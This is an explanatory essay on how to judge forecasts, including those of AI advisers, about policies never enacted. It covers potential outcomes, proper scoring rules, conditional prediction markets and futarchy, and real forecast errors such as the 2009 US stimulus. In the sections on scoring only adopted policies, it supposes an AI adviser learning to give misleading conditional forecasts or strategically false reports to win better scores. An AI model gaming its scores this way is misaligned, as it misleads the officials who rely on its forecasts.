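# Calibration of AI forecasts about the effects of policies never enacted

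## What would make a forecast about a policy never enacted well calibrated?

A policy forecast is an estimate of what some outcome, such as employment, traffic or hospital admissions, would be if a government adopted a particular measure. Economists and civil servants have long made such forecasts. Anyone can now get one in seconds from an AI model, usually a large language model (a system trained on very large amounts of text), and often with a range of uncertainty. Such ranges are usually tested for calibration, which means checking whether, over many forecasts, about 80% of the results fall inside the forecaster's 80% ranges. Many proposals never become policy, so there are no results to check those forecasts against.

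In an invented case, a city council is considering a charge on cars entering the centre, and a councillor asks an AI adviser how it would affect traffic in its first year. About 100,000 cars now enter on a weekday. The adviser forecasts 98,000 without the charge and 84,000 with it, a reduction of 14,000, and gives an 80% interval of 8,000 to 20,000 for the reduction. The council votes the charge down. A year later, counters on the approach roads register 95,000 cars a day.

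We can use the actual count of 95,000 to grade only one of the adviser's numbers, the forecast of 98,000 without a charge, which was 3,000 too high. To grade the forecast of the charge's effect, we would also need the traffic count under the charge in the same city and year. If that count would have been 81,000, the charge would have removed 14,000 cars, exactly as forecast. If it would have been 90,000, the charge would have removed 5,000, which is outside the forecast interval. No traffic count taken in the city can rule out either possibility, because the charge was never enacted.

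### The missing outcome

Statisticians write the two possibilities as potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome with the policy, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and the policy effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). Let W equal 1 if the council adopts the charge and 0 if it doesn't. What the counters register is then

Y = (1 − W) × Y(0) + W × Y(1),

an identity that Imbens and Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, use for people who did or did not enter a job-training programme. Whatever W is, one of the two terms drops out. Here W is 0, so Y is Y(0), and Y(1) is a counterfactual outcome: what would have happened under a course of action that nobody took.

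Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. For example, a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot also spend that year on the standard one. Holland emphasises the word "observe" because it is still possible to learn about an effect by making assumptions. A laboratory scientist may assume that equipment would have behaved today as it did yesterday. A city that runs a charge for six months and compares the traffic with the six months before makes the same kind of assumption, with less justification. Holland calls such assumptions untestable, so careful work can make them convincing but not certain.

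The statistical approach estimates the average effect of a policy rather than its effect on a single unit. It exposes some units to the policy and others to the alternative, then compares their average outcomes. A randomised experiment assigns the units by chance, so that the two groups differ on average only in the treatment. This works well when the units are pupils or patients. But the unit can also be a country, as Heckman (2008) points out in *Econometric Causality*, and a national government has only one country, so it cannot form two groups to compare.

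Holland also points out that an effect is always relative to some alternative. A forecast of an effect therefore has to state its baseline, or it isn't clear what would count as being right. Suppose the council rejects the charge and then doubles its parking fees. The 95,000 is then the traffic under higher fees, and it can't be used to check even the adviser's forecast for "no charge", unless "no charge" meant "no charge, whatever else the council does".

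People often run together three questions that differ in what anyone gets to see.

| Question | What it asks for | What anyone can observe |
|---|---|---|
| What effect would the rejected charge have had? | Y(1) − Y(0) | Y(0) |
| What would traffic have been without a charge that passed? | Y(0) | Y(1) |
| How many cars will enter next year? | Y | Y |

Time alone grades only the forecast of next year's level. Adopting the policy would not have helped as much as one might think, since it only changes which outcome is missing: a count of 81,000 under the charge leaves open what the count would have been without it. (Forecasts of the form "if the council adopts this, then..." have a trouble of their own, because they also reflect the circumstances in which a council would adopt it.)

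Policies never enacted also differ in how hard they are to forecast. Heckman separates three tasks: evaluating policies that governments have tried, applying those results to new places or groups, and forecasting policies that nobody has ever experienced. Forecasting the effects of a charge that other cities already run is the second task. Forecasting the effects of a tax that no government has levied is the third, which Heckman describes as "a fundamental problem in knowledge", since the only material for it is past history. In lecture slides also titled *Econometric Causality*, Heckman (2023) adds that programme evaluation can assess such policies only through demonstration programmes, which require somebody to try the policy. Heckman instead favours an explicit economic model of how people choose, which an analyst can run under rules that have never existed. Such a model produces a forecast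 but not the outcome needed to grade it.

### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events to which the forecaster gives a 30% probability occur in the long run. For intervals, the equivalent is coverage, the share of results that fall inside. Calibration doesn't measure how narrow the intervals are, which statisticians call sharpness. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. They also note that calibration is a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes, while sharpness is a property of the forecasts only. Anyone can therefore see how sharp the adviser's interval is on the day of the council meeting, but if the council votes no, nobody will ever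 observe the outcome needed to assess its calibration.

Suppose 50 job programmes each go through a large randomised experiment, and two advisers forecast the effects on the employment rate before the results are in. Adviser A studies each programme and gives it its own 80% interval, on average 6 percentage points wide. Thirty of the 50 results fall inside, so A's coverage is 60% rather than the claimed 80%. Bad luck is a poor explanation for the gap, so A is overconfident. If the 50 questions are independent, a calibrated forecaster expects 40 hits and would get 30 or fewer in about one in a thousand such records. If one recession lowered employment in half the programmes at once, the results would count as far fewer than 50 independent ones, and luck would be a better explanation.

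Adviser B gives every programme the same interval, from a 10-point fall to a 10-point rise, and 40 of the 50 results fall inside it, so B's coverage is 80%. But because the intervals are identical, they don't help a minister choose between two programmes.

Adviser B resembles the "climatological" forecaster in a weather simulation by Gneiting and colleagues. On each of 10,000 occasions, the simulation first draws a state of the atmosphere and then draws the weather around that state. An ideal forecaster knows the state each time, while the climatological forecaster ignores it and always issues the same long-run distribution. The standard calibration check plots where in each forecast distribution the outcome lands. The plot was essentially flat for both, as it should be for a calibrated forecaster, so it could not distinguish them. They differ only in sharpness. With the simulation's parameters,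 the ideal forecaster's 80% intervals are about 2.6 units wide and the climatological forecaster's about 3.6.

### Scoring rules

Proper scoring rules reward both properties with a single number. A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a score. It is proper if forecasters expect their best score from reporting what they believe.

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the Brier score for weather forecasts. It applies to events that either happen or don't. In its simplest form, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% therefore expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 ×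 0.49 = 0.21 by saying 70%, and 0.25 by saying 90% to sound decisive.

Effects are usually quantities, and the continuous ranked probability score for a forecast of a quantity adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "will the result be at most this much?" *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that this score equals the average distance between the forecast and the result, minus half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to 10,000 and 20,000 fewer cars, and the result is 12,000 fewer. The average distance to the result is (2,000 + 8,000) / 2 = 5,000. Two draws from the forecast differ by 10,000 half the time and are otherwise equal, so they differ by 5,000 on average. The score is 5,000 − 2,500 = 2,500 cars. The score for a point forecast is its absolute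 error, so a forecast of 15,000 fewer cars would score 3,000.

Gneiting and Raftery propose the interval score, which is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the result falls outside it. Lower scores are again better. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance between the result and the nearest end of the interval. Suppose Adviser A's 20 misses fall 1.5 points outside the interval on average, and Adviser B's ten misses fall 2 points outside on average.

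- Adviser A: 6 + 0.4 × 10 × 1.5 = 12
- Adviser B: 20 + 0.2 × 10 × 2 = 24

The overconfident adviser, A, beats the calibrated one by a factor of two, and most ministers would probably agree with the ranking. But the ranking depends on how large A's misses are. If A had missed by 5 points on average, A would have scored 26 and lost.

A can also be corrected. Suppose ten of A's misses were less than a point outside the interval, averaging half a point, and the other ten were more than a point outside, averaging 2.5 points. Widening every interval by a point at each end then raises the coverage to 80% and the width to 8, and the score improves to 8 + 0.2 × 10 × 1.5 = 11. Nobody could have worked out that correction without the 50 results.

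A good average score does not prove that forecasts are calibrated. *Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy* (Cooke, 2022) gives the example of an expert who assigns a probability of one half to heads on each of 100 coin tosses. Each toss gets a Brier score of 0.25 whichever way it lands, so the expert gets the same total for 100 heads in a row as for 50 heads and 50 tails, even though 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence against the forecasts. This is a reason to report coverage alongside the score, and *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) describes examining calibration and sharpness separately as normal diagnostic practice.

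Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters answered the same questions, because some things are easier to predict than others. An AI model with an average score of 0.10 on one set of policy questions may be a worse forecaster than a model with 0.20 on another set.

### What a record can show about an unscored forecast

Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts. A single forecast can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, even once the result is known, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals miss one time in five. Ten forecasts are not much better, because the same forecaster gets six or fewer right about 12% of the time. If a policy is never enacted, there is no result to check even one forecast against.

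So what could it mean to say that the adviser's interval for the congestion charge was well calibrated? The most defensible reading is that the interval belongs to a class of forecasts whose intervals would contain the true effects at the stated rate, if someone could see the true effects. Nobody can count hits in that class. What people can count is hits on other questions by the same forecaster. Getting from those questions to the charge takes an assumption:

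*The unscored questions resemble the scored ones in the ways that matter, so that results would fall inside the forecaster's intervals as often on the unscored questions as they do on the scored ones.*

This resemblance assumption is similar to the scientist's assumption about yesterday's equipment and has the same standing. It can be more or less plausible, and comparing a forecaster's record on different kinds of scored questions can show how well accuracy on one kind carries over to another. However, the assumption can't be checked directly for questions that will never have results.

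Researchers run experiments on things they can randomise, which favours small, cheap and short interventions. Governments may reject a proposal because it is expensive or because nobody knows what it would do. Rejected policies are therefore unlikely to resemble a random sample of the policies that experiments cover, so a forecaster who is well calibrated on experiments may not be well calibrated on rejected policies.

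Methods with the same overall coverage can also behave very differently on the cases of interest. Gneiting and Raftery compared three methods of making 95% intervals for a simulated process whose uncertainty changes from step to step, with 100,000 forecasts each. All three achieved almost exactly 95% coverage. The narrowest intervals had an average width of 3.79, compared with 4.00 for the method that used the true conditional distribution. The narrowest method had a worse interval score than that method because its interval shrank to a single point when the uncertainty was highest. An adviser who made forecasts this way would have an excellent record on familiar policies but would be most confident about the policies least like any before them.

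Biases can also cancel out when forecasts are pooled. Gneiting and colleagues include an example, taken from Hamill, of a forecaster who on each occasion is equally likely to be too high, too low or too vague. Every forecast is wrong in some way, yet the overall calibration check looks almost perfect. Similarly, a policy adviser who is too hopeful about training schemes and too gloomy about tax changes could have a pooled record that looks fine, but a minister who asked about a training scheme would get a forecast that is too hopeful.

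*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) suggests that a model's track record needs to be divided fairly finely by subject. Gao, Han and Liang gave OpenAI's GPT-4, a model with training data up to April 2023, descriptions of respondents to an American household survey and asked it to predict facts about them. They then measured how many real survey responses a conventional statistical method needed to do as well. It needed at least 590 for home ownership, but for smoking they could not rule out that one was enough. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so these numbers are dated. But even with the same model and survey, a good record on housing would have been a poor guide to accuracy on smoking.

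Forecasters' confidence in their own calibration doesn't show that they are well calibrated. Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian, someone whose probabilities follow and are updated by the rules of probability, expects to be well calibrated whether or not those probabilities are any good. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that this expectation always holds if the forecaster learns the outcomes of all previous events before each new forecast. Without that feedback, it depends on a further condition, even when the forecaster regards the events as exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference. An adviser who has never seen a result for a rejected policy therefore has less reason than a weather forecaster to expect to be well calibrated.

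A councillor with one decision to make can still learn from an adviser's calibration record. *The calibration question* (1984) contains the strong objection that long-run frequencies are of no relevance to the probability of any particular event. That seems right, but the same paper treats calibration as a characteristic of an assessor's entire body of opinion, which is roughly how a sensible councillor would use it. If a congestion charge is enough like the 50 programmes, Adviser A's 30 hits out of 50 are a good reason to treat A's next interval as too narrow, though they don't reveal what the charge would do.

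### Predicting levels and predicting effects

The easiest way to violate the resemblance assumption is to judge an AI model's forecasts of policy effects by its record of forecasting levels, such as next year's unemployment rate. This is tempting because levels can be observed whatever the government does, and a model can build up hundreds of scored forecasts of them in a few months.

Yang (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, faced the problem with online loans. A lending platform can observe a loan's return only at the interest rate the borrower paid. Yang asked a language model for the returns at other rates and, having nothing to check them against, checked the model on observed returns instead. Yang calls success on observed outcomes "a necessary, but not sufficient, condition".

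Accuracy on the observed outcome is necessary because that outcome is one of the two that make up the effect. If a model can't accurately forecast Y(0), the outcome without the policy, even when it can be observed, there is little reason to trust its forecast of Y(1), the outcome with the policy. The exception is when the errors in the two forecasts cancel. In the congestion example, the adviser's forecast of traffic without the charge was 3,000 too high. If the forecast with the charge was also 3,000 too high, the estimated effect is exactly right. A forecaster who misjudges the local economy but understands drivers could do this regularly, but a record on levels gives no reason to expect the errors to match.

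Forecasting levels accurately isn't sufficient, because most of what makes a level predictable has nothing to do with the policy. Someone who forecasts each year that traffic will be 2% below last year's would also have said 98,000, and would have been about 3% off. That is a decent record, but the method doesn't take congestion charges into account. It gives the same number with and without the charge, which implies that the charge has no effect. As long as the council keeps rejecting charges, every result is a Y(0), and no number of them will show that the method leaves out the charge's effect.

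Small errors in forecasting the two outcomes can also add up to a large error in the effect. Gao and colleagues show that the squared error of the effect is at most twice the sum of the squared errors of the two outcomes. The congestion example can reach that ceiling. Suppose the adviser's forecast was 3,000 cars too high without the charge and 3,000 too low with it, so that the true count with the charge would have been 87,000. The true effect is then 8,000 fewer cars, while the forecast was 14,000 fewer. In thousands of cars, the squared error is 6² = 36, which equals the ceiling of 2 × (3² + 3²). The forecast effect was off by 75%, even though each forecast count was within about 3.5% of the truth.

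For this reason Gao and colleagues score effects separately. They propose asking the model directly for the effect of a treatment on a described person, such as the effect of free health insurance on how often they visit a doctor. No one can observe that person's effect, but in a randomised experiment a transformation gives each participant a number that equals their effect on average. If a coin flip decides who gets the insurance, the transformation doubles everyone's number of visits and makes it negative for those who didn't get it. If the insured average 5 visits and the rest average 4, the two halves average +10 and −8 after the transformation, and the mean over everyone is 1, which is the average effect. Researchers can then compare forecasts of the effect by how close they come to these numbers, for any treatment that has been randomly assigned.

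## Why not wait and score the forecasts for whichever policy is adopted?

Many proposals are still undecided when someone asks for a forecast, and governments adopt some of them. An adviser could therefore forecast what will happen if each proposal passes and what will happen if it doesn't. Each decision would make it possible to check one of the two forecasts against what happened. After a few hundred decisions, both kinds of forecast would have a track record, and the difference between a proposal's two forecasts might look like a trustworthy estimate of its effect.

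Prediction markets already use pairs of conditional forecasts. In an ordinary prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, describes a conditional version. A buyer who pays $0.12 gets it back if the condition isn't met, and otherwise gets $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The organiser can run one market on what happens if a policy passes and another on what happens if it fails, then refund the bets in the market whose condition wasn't met.

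### Why the difference isn't the effect

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem in *Reciprocal Scoring* with the example of a mask mandate in a pandemic. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying. So a forecaster who is sure that a mandate would save lives may still expect more deaths if a mandate is imposed than if it isn't.

In a hypothetical example of how large the problem can get, severe and mild epidemics are equally likely, and a mandate cuts deaths by 10% in both.

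| | Severe epidemic | Mild epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths without a mandate | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Deaths with a mandate | 360,000 | 90,000 |
| Probability of a mandate | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Half of all epidemics get a mandate, and four in five of those are severe. Among the epidemics without one, only one in five is severe. Expected deaths are then:

- given a mandate: 0.8 × 360,000 + 0.2 × 90,000 = 306,000
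- given none: 0.2 × 400,000 + 0.8 × 100,000 = 160,000

Subtracting the average of 160,000 deaths without a mandate from the 306,000 with one makes mandates appear to cause 146,000 deaths. The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* expects confused policy-makers to make this mistake. A mandate actually saves 40,000 lives in a severe epidemic and 10,000 in a mild one, or 25,000 on average. But the epidemics that get mandates would have killed 340,000 people on average without them, 180,000 more than the epidemics that don't get mandates. Mandates save an average of 34,000 people in the epidemics that get them, which reduces the difference to 146,000.

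The 306,000 and the 160,000 are conditional forecasts. They are correct forecasts of deaths if the government adopts the mandate and if it doesn't, but they also reflect the circumstances that would lead to each choice. A minister deciding whether to impose a mandate needs interventional forecasts, which give the outcome of imposing or withholding it regardless of those circumstances: 225,000 deaths with a mandate and 250,000 without. Statisticians write the conditional probability of A given B as P(A|B) and the interventional probability as P(A|do(B)).

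Scoring forecasts only for the adopted policy rewards the mistake of giving conditional forecasts in place of interventional ones. In epidemics with mandates, deaths average 306,000, so the interventional forecast of 225,000 will look 81,000 too low on average. Its typical (root-mean-square) error is 135,000, against 108,000 for the conditional forecast of 306,000. In epidemics without mandates, the typical errors are 150,000 for the interventional forecast and 120,000 for the conditional one. Training an AI adviser on such scores would therefore teach it to give the conditional forecasts, which make mandates appear to increase deaths.

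Karger and colleagues reword the question to ask what would happen if the government implemented the policy immediately, with everything else equal, so that forecasters can ignore the politics and think about the epidemiology. This is the right question for a minister, but observing what happens after an ordinary adoption doesn't answer it. If a government imposes a mandate because hospitals are filling up, the outcome reflects the worsening epidemic as well as the mandate. Karger and colleagues therefore score forecasters on how well they predict one another's forecasts.

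### Deciding by lottery

If the government decided by coin flip whether to impose a mandate, adoption would no longer depend on severity. Mandates would be equally likely in severe and mild epidemics, and deaths would average 225,000 with a mandate and 250,000 without. Conditional and interventional forecasts would then be the same, and both could be scored against actual outcomes.

The lottery doesn't have to be even, as long as its probabilities are known. Suppose an option has probability p, and s is the score that its forecast would get if the lottery picked it. The scorer records s/p if the lottery picks the option and 0 if it doesn't. On average the recorded score is

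p × (s/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = s,

which is the score that the forecast would have got if everyone could see what happens under that option. For example, a penalty of 50 on an option with a one-in-five chance goes into the record as 250 one time in five and as 0 otherwise, which averages 50. The rare occasions on which the lottery picks an unlikely option stand in for all the occasions on which it doesn't.

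But the record becomes very noisy when p is small. The variance of the recorded score is

p × (s/p)² − s² = s² × (1 − p)/p,

which grows without limit as p shrinks. The last column of the table assumes independent decisions with the same p and s.

| Probability of the option | Standard deviation of the recorded score | Decisions needed to estimate s to within about 10% (one standard error) |
|---|---|---|
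| 0.5 | 1 × s | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3 × s | 900 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 × s | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 31.6 × s | 99,900 |

If p is 0, s/p is undefined, and the lottery never produces an outcome to score. Chen, Kash and colleagues prove in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that no other formula would solve this. They consider two experts whose beliefs differ only about an option that has no chance of adoption. Any given report earns both experts the same expected score, so no scoring rule can give each of them a strict reason to report what they believe. A rule that strictly rewards honesty exists if and only if every option has some chance of adoption.

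### Forecasts that change the decision

The division by p matters most when the forecasts affect p, as advice is supposed to do. If an adviser forecasts 400,000 deaths without a mandate and this persuades the government to impose one, nobody can count the deaths that would have occurred without it. Market prices can also influence policy. *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* argues that when President Trump announced tariffs, share prices fell only about a tenth as much as they would have for permanent tariffs, because investors expected the government to respond to the fall. The post gives no calculation for this figure, but if it is roughly right, anyone who read the fall as a forecast of the tariffs' effect would have underestimated the effect about tenfold.

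The economist Robin Hanson proposed using conditional markets to make decisions in 1999. His 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, compare the probability of war if American troops move with the probability if they don't. Under the simplest rule, which *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) calls MAX, the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast.

Scoring only the forecasts for the adopted policy gives experts a reason to lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows this with a company that uses a prediction market to choose between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance, and it pays experts for improving on the previous forecast. The last expert to report agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one third. If this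 expert is honest, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert instead reports one third for solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and the expert can expect to gain 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. The company then makes the worse investment, even though the expert's forecast for solar was accurate. Training an AI adviser on its scores for adopted options could reinforce the same behaviour.

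Suppose the company instead takes the better-looking option with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and divides each payment by the probability of the option taken. The honest expert now expects to gain 2/9 (about 0.22) for the solar correction, no matter how unlikely the company is to pick solar. The liar expects to gain the same amount for solar but lose 0.32 for the false report on wind, a net loss of 0.10.

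To keep forecasts honest in this way, the company must sometimes pick an option that it expects to be worse. It can make such picks rarer, but *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* shows that the organiser's worst-case loss then grows without limit, since a one-in-a-thousand pick multiplies a payment by a thousand. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) treats this as a reason to look for designs that don't need random choices. Chen and colleagues propose asking a single expert only for a recommendation, and paying the expert in a way that rewards naming the option the decision-maker would prefer. That can produce a good decision without a random choice, but it doesn't grade anyone's forecast for the rejected option.

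People accept lotteries when the stakes are small. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2025), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists bet on whether 41 published experiments would replicate. The traders knew that the researchers would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random. If the random pair came from the other 17, each of those had about a 12% chance of being chosen, so a bet on any study could count. An unnecessary replication wastes some money and time, but an unnecessary tax or mask mandate is much harder to impose by lottery.

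### The dispute over conditional markets

Bloggers have argued for a decade about how much of this matters in practice, mostly when discussing futarchy, Hanson's proposal that voters choose the goals and conditional markets determine the policies. Anders_H made the general objection in 2015 in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, Dynomight compared conditional markets to observational studies, with all the same problems.

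In a later post, Dynomight uses two coins to examine whether putting the market in charge of the decision would help. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads; otherwise it always lands tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 for heads, and refund bets on the other. A is the better coin to flip, but traders should pay more for B. If they learn that B always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip A, and they will get their money back. If they learn that B always lands heads, they will win. Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, ran this market, and B's type was due to be revealed 24 hours before the close. According to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, B rose to 90%.

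Dynomight also proves that no change to the payouts can fix this if the organiser cancels bets whenever the final price is too low. Two traders may agree about everything that happens when the bet stands but disagree about what would have happened otherwise. They will bid the same, so their disagreement can't affect the price. Chen and colleagues had already made much the same argument about options with no chance of being chosen.

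In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the coin prices are badly biased and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. But he argues that the bias arises only if new information arrives after traders set the prices and someone then uses it to decide. The mask example supports this. If forecasters already know that the epidemic is severe, their two answers are 360,000 and 400,000, and the difference is the true effect. Hanson would therefore let people with inside information trade, and would announce the time of the decision just before it comes. If the date is open, he would hold a market before each possible date, with "wait" as an option.

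Hanson goes further in *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, arguing that nobody needs to assess a causal relation because one can pick the option with the best expected outcome. With the figures of 306,000 and 160,000, that rule rejects a mandate that saves lives, so its reliability depends on the precautions against hidden information.

The Manifold newsletter describes the coin market as an artificial edge case, comparable to gerrymandering in a republic. It also reports that a market beat a human player 4–3 at rock-paper-scissors, though random play would win such a match half the time. Hanson's precautions seem workable for a company board that votes on a fixed day. Legislation is harder, because months can pass between a forecast and a vote, and a government learns a lot in that time. The decision can also reveal what the decision-maker is like. Dynomight's example is a market on nuclear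 war if an American president declares a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The declaration would suggest that the president was in an aggressive mood and might also do other dangerous things, so the price would reflect more than the effect of the no-fly zone.

*Decision Selection Bias* suggests another of Hanson's remedies, which is for a futarchy to randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise have accepted, since cancelling a wanted change does less harm than imposing an unwanted one. With the mask numbers, this barely helps if forecasters still answer "how many deaths if there is no mandate?", because ordinary rejections far outnumber the random ones and the answer rises only from 160,000 to about 169,000. A commenter under the post asks whether the market would have to be conditional on the random rejection itself, and it would. Deaths average 340,000 in the randomly rejected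 cases and 306,000 with a mandate, and the difference of 34,000 is the true average effect in epidemics where the government wants a mandate. Where the government doesn't want one, a mandate would save 16,000 lives on average, but the lottery never imposes one there, so forecasts of that effect can't be graded.

*No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* proposes a design that covers unwanted policies. The organiser cancels every bet 99.9% of the time and can then use the prices however it likes. The other 0.1% of the time, a random draw picks the policy and the bets stand, so traders have reason to forecast what each policy would do if someone imposed it. Commenters object that hardly anyone would research bets that almost never count, and that manipulating the prices would be cheap. The reply is to offer a thousand times the subsidy, which costs about the same because the organiser pays it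 only one time in a thousand. This may work for an exchange with a million markets, but a parliament with 200 proposals a year would hold such a draw about once every five years and would have to enact the policy it picked.

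## How accurate have economists' forecasts of policy effects been?

Governments rarely choose policies at random, so nearly all the evidence on the accuracy of policy forecasts comes from policies they chose deliberately. Economists forecast the effects of many of these policies, and other economists later estimated the actual effects. Those later estimates are needed to judge the forecasts, because what happens after a policy starts also depends on other events.

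### Splitting a miss into three parts

Write B for the outcome without the policy and E for the policy's effect, and put a hat on the forecaster's estimate of either. The forecaster predicts B̂ + Ê(assumed), using the policy as they expect it to be. The outcome is B + E(enacted), which depends on the policy as the government actually carries it out. The difference between the two is then

outcome − forecast = [B − B̂] + [Ê(enacted) − Ê(assumed)] + [E(enacted) − Ê(enacted)].

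The bracketed terms are the baseline error, the policy error and the effect error. The policy error compares the results of running the forecaster's method on the assumed policy and on the enacted one. Only the effect error is direct evidence of how well the forecaster understands what policies do.

Suppose the council in the congestion example had halved the charge before passing it. The adviser had forecast 84,000 cars with the full charge, which is 98,000 without it less a reduction of 14,000, and would have forecast a reduction of only 8,000 for the half-price charge. The actual count is 88,000, or 4,000 more than forecast. If traffic without any charge would have been 95,000, the baseline error is −3,000, the policy error is +6,000 and the effect error is +1,000. The adviser forecast the effect quite well, but this is hard to tell from the total error.

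In a real case nobody knows the 95,000. An analyst can work out only the sum of B and E(enacted) from the outcome, and has to estimate one to get the other. If their estimate of the effect is off by 1,000 cars, their figure for the baseline error will be off by 1,000 in the opposite direction.

### The 2009 stimulus

In January 2009, during a deep recession in the United States, President-elect Obama's advisers Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein projected unemployment with and without a package of spending and tax cuts. For the last quarter of 2010, they projected about 7.0% with the package and 8.8% without it, so the forecast effect was a reduction of 1.8 percentage points. According to The New Republic's *Five Years Later, the Recovery Act Still Isn't Getting Enough Credit*, their chart showed unemployment staying below 8% with the package, but it peaked at 10.0%. It averaged about 9.5%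 in the last quarter of 2010, 2.5 points above the forecast with the package and also above the forecast without it.

Romer and Bernstein assumed a package close in size to the one Congress passed. They assumed slightly over $775 billion, and the enacted package had an estimated cost of $787 billion, which was later revised to about $831 billion.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) regularly estimated the effect. Its *Estimated Impact of ARRA Employment and Economic Output* (2011) put the reduction in unemployment in that quarter at 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points. CBO's *Estimated Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act on Employment* (2012) widened the range to between 0.3 and 1.9 points. The table splits the 2.5-point miss for three values in the wider range, treating the policy error as zero.

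| Reduction due to the stimulus | Unemployment without it | Baseline error | Effect error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 9.8% | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| 1.1 points | 10.6% | +1.8 | +0.7 |
| 1.9 points | 11.4% | +2.6 | −0.1 |

The baseline was at least a percentage point too low, which may account for the forecast's entire error. The economy was already weaker than early data showed. The government first estimated that output shrank at an annual rate of 3.8% at the end of 2008, and later revisions more than doubled that figure.

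The New Republic argues that Romer and Bernstein were wrong about the crisis, not the stimulus. That seems mostly right, but they probably overstated the stimulus's effect too. They forecast that the package would raise gross domestic product (GDP) by 3.7% and employment by about 3.7 million in that quarter, above the top of CBO's ranges, 3.5% and 3.5 million. Even the White House's own Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Economic Impact of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act* (2014), estimated that GDP rose by only 2 to 2.5% from late 2009 to mid-2011 because of the package.

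But CBO's figures are not an independent check, because CBO used much the same method as Romer and Bernstein. It multiplied the money actually spent by estimates of the effect per dollar, which it drew from economic models and earlier policies. CBO itself says that data on the economy since 2009 "add only limited information" about the law's impact.

Comparisons between states come closer to a real test. Some of the money was distributed by formulas, based for example on a state's miles of federal highway, that had little to do with how the recession was affecting each state. Equitable Growth's *What have we learned about geographic cross-sectional fiscal multipliers?* describes how economists can therefore compare job growth in states that received more and less. Such studies estimate that each job cost $25,000 to $125,000, with about $50,000 as the preferred figure. *Geographic Cross-Sectional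 Fiscal Spending Multipliers* (Chodorow-Reich 2019) concludes that a dollar of spending raises national output by $1.70 or more if the central bank doesn't respond. Romer and Bernstein had assumed about $1.60 for government purchases, so this evidence suggests that their figure for spending was not too high. Applying state results to the nation requires further assumptions, though, because a state doesn't pay for its own federal grants and part of the money flows to neighbouring states.

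### Austerity

One country's miss can't separate the baseline error from the effect error, but the misses of many countries sometimes can. After 2009, European governments planned spending cuts and tax rises of very different sizes, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast growth for all of them. Blanchard and Leigh (2013), in *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers*, compared the size of each country's plan with the IMF's miss:

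miss = α + β × planned cuts + other errors.

α captures any excess optimism the IMF had about Europe as a whole, and β measures how growth relative to forecast varied with the size of planned budget cuts. If the IMF had correctly estimated how much cuts reduce growth, β should be about zero, because countries planning large cuts would do no worse relative to forecast than countries planning small ones. For 26 European economies in 2010–11, β was about −1.1, meaning that each extra 1% of GDP in planned cuts was associated with growth about 1.1 percentage points lower than forecast. Forecasters at the time typically assumed that cuts of this size would reduce GDP by about 0.5%, so the actual loss would have been about 1.6%, or about three times as much.

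This reading requires that the IMF's baseline errors were unrelated to the size of the cuts. Governments in the worst trouble made the biggest cuts, and if the IMF also underestimated how bad things were in those countries, β includes damage from the rest of the crisis as well as from austerity. Blanchard and Leigh controlled for several such problems, including banking crises and high public debt, and still found the relation. That makes it credible that the IMF misjudged the effect of the cuts, though other hidden problems could still account for some of the apparent error.

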